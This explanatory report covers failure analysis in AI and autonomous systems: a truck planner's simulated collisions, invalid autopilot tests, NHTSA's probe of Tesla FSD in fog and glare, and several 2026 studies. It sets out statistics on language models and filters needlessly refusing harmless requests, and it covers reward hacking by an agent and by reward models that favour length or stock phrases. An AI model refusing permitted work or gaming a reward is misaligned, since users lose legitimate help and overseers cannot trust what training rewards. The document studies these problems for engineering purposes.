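A sequence can cause a collision even if parts of it are unnecessary. The truck crashed when the errors made the other vehicle seem further left than it was. The eigenfailures also contained a shift to the right before the collision, which Warner and colleagues describe as unnecessary and attribute to the agent's attempt to maximise its reward. This shift is a distractor that the search itself produced. An engineer who listed everything the collisions had in common would include it. Replaying the sequence without the shift would expose the mistake, but replaying the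 whole sequence would not.

The three groups also describe only the failures that this agent found. Agents of this kind tend to settle on one successful pattern and repeat it, and Warner and colleagues saw this happen here. Even among these collisions, the first three components accounted for only 40% of the variance in the lengthwise errors, so three patterns do not capture all the differences. The errors also came from an assumed noise model, so the groups may not match the mistakes of the truck's real sensors.

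### Failures caused by an invalid test

Avoiding four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically can, so Warner and colleagues count only the other five as planner failures. A test can also be unfair if it puts a system in a situation it was never meant to handle.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, describe an aircraft autopilot that should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Random testing produced many failures. In some, the nose pointed down and the engine had almost no power, so the aircraft could not have climbed whatever the autopilot did. The paper calls these failures "spurious", although they involve no spurious correlation. The autopilot does fail in these tests, but an engineer who takes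 them as evidence of a fault in the autopilot has found a false failure region.

Nobody had written down all the conditions that a valid test must meet, so Jodat and colleagues learned them from the failures.

1. They run random tests and give each result a number that is negative for a failure and further from zero the clearer the result.
2. If there are many more passes than failures, or the reverse, they generate and run additional tests of the rarer kind.
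3. They train several models to predict the number for new tests, using whichever model is currently the most accurate. If its prediction is clearly positive or negative even after allowing for its usual error, they accept it. Otherwise they run the test and retrain the models on the result.
4. They learn simple "if–then" rules that separate failures from passes.
5. A person with knowledge of the system decides which rules describe invalid tests.

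For the autopilot, one rule predicts failure if the pitch control is at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. The researchers confirmed in the handbook of the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, that a pilot has to raise the throttle and keep the nose up to climb. Another rule, for a program that divides a network's capacity between eight classes of traffic, predicts failure when three of the classes together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. An expert confirmed that such tests overload the network no matter how well the program works.

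On average, the learned models classified 83% of tests correctly. They identified 88% of the failures, but 28% of the tests they predicted would fail actually passed. An engineer who used them to skip tests would therefore discard some valid ones.

The last step needs the most care, because a real fault can produce an equally simple rule. For example, the rule "the robot drops the box if the floor is wet" describes a fault if the robot has to work on wet floors, but an invalid test if the operators have promised to keep the floors dry. Jodat and colleagues point out that a system still needs protection against invalid inputs, since a pilot's mistake or a broken sensor can produce them in real use.

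### Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare

Carmakers and regulators can disagree about which conditions a system should handle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies only on cameras to monitor the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how FSD behaves when camera visibility is poor, in conditions the agency considers relatively common.

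NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area of poor visibility, with causes including fog, airborne dust and sun glare. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The investigators defined the failure region by hand, from what the four crashes had in common. Glare and dust are physically different, but both reduce what a camera can see, so the region is based on a plausible cause as well as on the crash reports.

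By March 2026, the agency had identified nine such crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024, the agency was examining whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. It is now examining whether the part of FSD meant to detect impaired cameras does so and warns the driver in time. That part is itself a failure predictor, and the nine crashes may belong to a failure region that it misses. In the crashes investigators reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

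Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The number of crashes may be higher than nine, because Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

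Investigators can't tell from nine crashes in poor visibility how much poor visibility raises the risk. They would need crash rates per mile with FSD engaged, both in poor visibility and in clear conditions on similar roads. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, asks for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility. It requests details only of crashes in which visibility was poor, so investigators can't use those details to learn whether FSD also fails in other, unsuspected conditions.

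The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that keep FSD from correctly recognising objects or the road ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, since a car has wipers and headlights. So would a foggy drive on which FSD recognised everything correctly. The definition makes sense for deciding which crashes to investigate, but a failure rate calculated from such cases would be high almost by definition, as it was when an expert adjusted a search while looking at the errors. A measure that doesn't depend on how FSD performed, such as how far a person can see, would avoid this problem. In a separate question, NHTSA asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and asks for the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it.

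Other questions in the letter could provide stronger evidence about the cause. Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and the agency asks for tests of the system in poor visibility before and after the change. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". If the same car in the same fog detected obstacles with radar and missed them without it, that would be much better evidence than a count of crashes. However, a comparison between software versions could reflect other changes Tesla made at the same time.

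The agency also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking related to poor visibility, how many correct and false detections resulted, and whether the changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Braking for every patch of glare is annoying and sometimes dangerous, but raising the detector's threshold can make it miss real hazards. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

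Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes, needless braking and the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency was still collecting evidence in August and had not established a defect. If it finds one and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

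## Language models, alarming words and internal features

Developers train language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, so the model has to predict which requests are dangerous. A *needless refusal*, which papers often call over-refusal, is a false alarm. Suppose a model has learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of harm because most training requests containing it were violent. It then refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The word is a distractor, since the danger depends on what someone could do with the answer. The same model may answer a politely worded question about poisoning a neighbour. That question belongs to a missed failure region.

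### Pairs that share a word

XSTest, a set of test prompts from 2023, separates alarming words from harmful intent. It contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful ones for contrast. aiXamine's *XS Test*, a guide to an evaluation service that uses the set, describes one type based on words with two meanings, such as "execute", which is harmless in "to execute a plan". The contrasting prompts use such words in their violent sense. Engineers compared red boxes on wet and dry floors for the same reason, to vary the real danger while keeping the suspected distractor the same.

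If every prompt contained an alarming word, a filter that refused them all would be right on the 200 harmful prompts and wrong on the 250 harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 44%. A filter that refused nothing would be 56% accurate. Only a model that uses something besides the word can do well on both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

Recent models do well on the XSTest prompts. AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a Stanford database of AI tests, marks the set as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between good models.

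### Refusal rates in 2026

Newer tests are larger and harder. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran several of them on six models in August 2026, with one reply per prompt. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers both labelled it a refusal. All the tests in the table except HarmBench consist of prompts that their creators labelled harmless.

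| Test (number of prompts) | Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (250) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| PHTest (2,027) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| EVOREFUSE (582) | 2.2% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | 6.2% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject (1,187) | 15.7% | 15.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
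| HarmBench, harmful (191) | 59.7% | 82.2% | 71.2% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 98.4% |

All six models answered nearly every harmless prompt in XSTest but refused at least 15% of those in FalseReject. The harder tests use prompts designed to provoke refusals, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. The labels are also debatable. PHTest has a separate class of 1,149 "controversial" prompts, and Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of them.

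The model can refuse a request, and Anthropic also runs filters, separate classifiers that can stop a request before or during the answer. A filter stopped Opus 5 on 794 of the 7,664 prompts that Jordan tried, and the model itself refused 790. Of the prompts the filter stopped, 517 were labeled harmless. The filter stopped about 9% of the harmless prompts and 22% of the harmful ones, so a stop was only a weak sign of harm in general. But Anthropic aims such filters mainly at particular fields, and a fair test would count only harmful prompts from those fields.

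Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, had stricter filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work that an attacker could also use, such as virology and toxicology.

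Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, states that the cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless work out of caution. The designers of such a filter can know that most people who ask about a topic mean no harm, and still decide that missing one attacker would be worse than refusing many students.

Developers also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to models from many companies. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

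### Names of groups and countries

The alarming word can also be the name of a group of people. Hateful texts mention some groups often, so a classifier trained on them can learn a group's name as a sign of hate. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 11.5% of those that referred to Latino people. In one case, a related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

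Hostile prompts about other groups produced harmful text more often. The model Airavata produced it for 9% of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the study. A developer who looked only at average refusal rates would miss both problems.

A model can also refuse more prompts about one group simply because more of the test prompts about that group are hostile. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculated refusal rates separately for harmless and hostile prompts and combined them in the same proportions for every group. The correction changed Llama-3-8B's rates by at most 1.2 percentage points. Swapping one group's name for another in the same prompt would test more directly whether the name causes the refusal.

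The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) compares countries in a similar way. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked models for politically critical flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. Whether the country is a distractor depends on the task. A critical flyer may endanger its author more under a repressive government, but criticism is also most needed there.

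### Refusing less without helping more

As with braking for glare, making a system less cautious reduces false alarms but lets more real dangers through. But one system can do better than another on both measures if it recognises danger better. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rates of needless refusals and harmful answers (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of toxic ones. Airavata did far worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

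Jordan's six models show a trade-off. The models that refused more of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts also refused more of HarmBench's harmful ones, with only GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3 Flash out of order. Opus 5 seems to avoid the trade-off until its filter is included. The filter and model together stopped 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard and 94.3% of HarmBench, almost the same rates as GPT-5 mini's written refusals. These six models all come from large companies and may be closer in skill than the 21 others, which would make differences in refusal threshold easier to see.

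The cleanest comparison keeps the model fixed. Anthropic tested several models without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and again on its website, where the system prompt includes safety advice. The separate filters were off in both cases.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, website | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, website |
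|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Every model became both safer and more likely to refuse needlessly. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, then over 10,000 sensitive requests the instructions would stop Fable 5.1 from giving about five harmful answers and make it refuse about 34 harmless requests. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts used, and Anthropic's harmless prompts are much easier than the public ones. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of Anthropic's harmless prompts and 15.7% of the prompts in FalseReject.

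Successive models from one company can show the same tradeoff. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that in coding tests related to cyberattacks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot. The models needlessly refused 11.9% of instructions on average, and across all 72, the rate of needless refusals was unrelated to how often a model carried out harmful instructions. Among the safest families, though, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with Claude Opus 4.6 refusing 33.5%.

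### Training on the contrast

Trying to reduce needless refusals by weakening whatever produces them inside the model would probably remove warranted refusals too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares lists of 3,000 internal features associated with refusal on different tests. The list for needless refusals on XSTest shares 2,784 features with the list for requests to assist in crimes. Some of the shared features may only encode the wording of a refusal, but a large overlap makes it hard to remove needless refusals without also removing warranted ones.

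*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead proposes *contrastive refinement*. Contrastive training pushes a network's internal representations of unlike examples apart and pulls those of like examples together. Suppose the network represents a prompt roughly as the sum of a part for its words and a part for its intent. Two prompts that share the word "kill" then have that word's contribution in common, so training can separate them only by their other differences. The pairs need to be varied, because if every harmless example is about computers, the network can learn "process" as a sign of safety, and an attacker could exploit that.

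The paper measures refusals by adding up the probabilities that the model's reply begins with each of a fixed set of typical openings, such as "I cannot". This can reveal that a model is close to refusing even when it answers. But the method again relies on word cues, and the set includes "No,", which might also begin a helpful answer to "Is it dangerous to kill this process?" Jordan found large errors in a similar method that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a reply. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because that model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, it gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

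### Reward models that prefer length or style

Developers often train language models with a reward model learned from people's comparisons, the same method that led simulated robots to spin their arms. People may prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. The language model then learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better. A reward model can also learn to reward polite openings and agreement with the user.

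*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method meant to prevent this.

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. An encoder converts $h$ into two shorter descriptions, a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$.
3. The reward depends only on $z^c$. A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can carry.
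4. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess people's preferences from $z^{nc}$. The encoder learns to make it fail.
5. A decoder rebuilds $h$ from both parts, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_{1}\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{3}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}-\lambda_{4}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

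The first term is the error in predicting preferences from $z^c$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part holds. The adversary's error has a minus sign because the encoder is trained to increase it. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

This procedure can't guarantee that the two parts match their names. Length is a problem because it predicts preferences in the training data. The adversary can therefore use length whenever $z^{nc}$ contains it, so the encoder learns to remove it from there. The decoder still needs length to rebuild $h$, and the easiest place to put it is the causal part. Only the limit on information discourages this, and it doesn't distinguish causes from other good predictors. As with the warehouse log, one set of comparisons doesn't show which predictors would still work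 if conditions changed.

In practice, CausalRM did better than this argument suggests. For training, Yang and colleagues added a distractor, the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. A reward model that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of these pairs, more than any of the four models achieved on ordinary test data. For testing, they added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers.

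| Reward model | Accuracy without the planted phrase | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

InfoRM limits information but has no non-causal part, so the limit seems to account for much of the improvement, and separating causal from non-causal parts for some of the rest. On four other collections of answers, CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, but on one of them InfoRM's accuracy fell less than CausalRM's (0.4 points compared with 3.6).

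The choice of reward model also affected the language models trained with it. A language model correctly answered 80.0% of mathematics problems from unfamiliar collections before this training, 83.1% after training with the standard reward model, and 89.6% after training with CausalRM. Training with GoalRM, which learns from contrasts between answers, raised accuracy to 88.5%, so most of the gain did not require a causal split.

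The evidence on length is weaker. Yang and colleagues sorted preferred mathematical solutions by length and compared average rewards. CausalRM's rewards hardly varied with length, while the other models tended to give *lower* rewards to longer solutions. But longer solutions may belong to harder problems, on which even a fair reward model might give lower rewards. Padding the same solution with harmless words would show whether length itself changes the reward.

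### Picking safety features out of 16,384

Engineers can also look for failure signals inside a network, which has far more features to search than any log. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that describes another network's internal activity using a few features out of thousands, then approximately rebuilds the activity from them. Researchers use it because a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things, while each extracted feature is meant to respond to one.

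Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, extracted 16,384 features from a reward model trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers, with safety as the main concern. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity over all preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected answers ($h_i^-$), and calculated

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total activity of a feature. It keeps a rarely active feature from scoring high because of a few chance appearances. The researchers ranked the features by the absolute value of $s_i$. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated how closely each feature related to safety, from 1 to 5. Thirty-two features with the top rating remained.

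To check the ranking, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the 100 highest-ranked features and 100 random ones. Ratings for the highest-ranked features clustered near 5, while those for the random features were spread out. On 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings exactly more than 80% of the time and never differed from them by more than two points.

This is good evidence that the ranking finds features related to safety. Any one of the 32 could still have ranked highly by chance, since the researchers report no correction for searching 16,384 features and no second set of pairs to confirm the results. With so many pairs, chance is probably a smaller problem than the possibility that a feature responds to a dangerous subject without showing whether an answer is safe. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the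 feature's score was +0.59, which means it was nearly four times as active in the preferred answers, or more. The preferred answers may have named the harm in order to reject it. If so, the description reflects their subject but misstates their intent, the same error a filter makes when it refuses any mention of killing.

Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to score every training pair. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller of two reward models fell from 92.3 to 71.8 on a safety test, but its score for ordinary conversation did not fall. Swapping a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8. When they instead removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores, the safety score rose to 94.2. Random removals of various sizes gave safety scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so the gain is small but probably real.

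The scores therefore identify pairs that matter for safety, but they don't show that the reward model uses the features. A separate classifier that recognised dangerous subjects might pick out the same pairs. To test whether the reward model uses a feature, the researchers would have to switch it off inside the model and see whether the model's preferences change.

### Features that accompany a robot's failures

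Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, searched for failure signals in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran it 50 times on each of ten simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs, and its success rate by task ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy.

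They extracted 2,048 features. For each feature, they scored every run by the feature's highest average activity over any 40 consecutive time steps, then examined the 30 runs with the highest scores. Of those 30 runs, 28 succeeded for feature 1578 and 29 failed for feature 480.

Rogers and colleagues did not correct for having searched 2,048 features, which would be a serious omission if the results were less extreme. If successes were spread at random over the runs, a given feature would have at least 28 successes in its top 30 runs about once in a million times. Chance alone is therefore not a plausible explanation, even among 2,048 features.

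The task is a more plausible distractor. Three of the four top-ranked failure features had all of their top 30 runs in the moka pot task, which failed 44 times out of 50. If a feature only recognised that scene, and its top 30 runs were a random sample of those 50, it would have about a 3% chance of showing at least 29 failures. Among 100 such features, about three would reach that mark by chance. Feature 480 is better evidence, because its top runs came from four tasks. The researchers watched the recordings and found that it was highly active when the robot had stalled near its target.

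Rogers and colleagues also used a logistic regression on all the features to predict failures while each run was in progress. They tested it on 95 held-out runs, 44 of which succeeded. They estimated when each failure became unavoidable by restoring earlier moments in the simulator and letting the robot continue several times. They counted a warning as useful only if it came before that point.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with a useful warning | Typical lead, in time steps |
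|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

These rates would produce mostly false alarms on a reliable robot. If they carried over to the warehouse robot, which drops 8% of its boxes, even the strictest threshold would produce about five false alarms for every useful warning.

The held-out runs came from the same ten tasks, so the predictor may only have learned which tasks are hard. Before failure became unavoidable, the predictor's AUC was 0.71. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's success rate would give an AUC of about 0.70. The two figures cover different sets of runs, so they don't prove that the predictor only identifies the task, but it might do little more than that early in a run. Comparing failures and successes within each task would settle this.

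Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when a feature became more active. Another model then used the descriptions to predict the features' activity on new clips, with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled. Individual descriptions were less dependable. The description for feature 850, an open gripper approaching a moka pot, predicted the feature's activity worse than chance. Feature 480 seemed to mean a stalled grasp in two tasks, but in a third it accompanied a mug near an open microwave.

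Several success features only tracked progress. Feature 1578 responded when the robot was carrying an object towards a basket, which it can do only after a successful grasp. Rogers and colleagues so call the features markers of success or failure, not causes. They did not test whether changing a feature would change the robot's behaviour, though earlier work they cite shows that altering some features of this kind can steer a robot. To test feature 480, an engineer could restore the simulator to the moment before a stall, suppress the feature and let the robot continue. If the robot stalls as often as before, the feature is only a marker of the stall.
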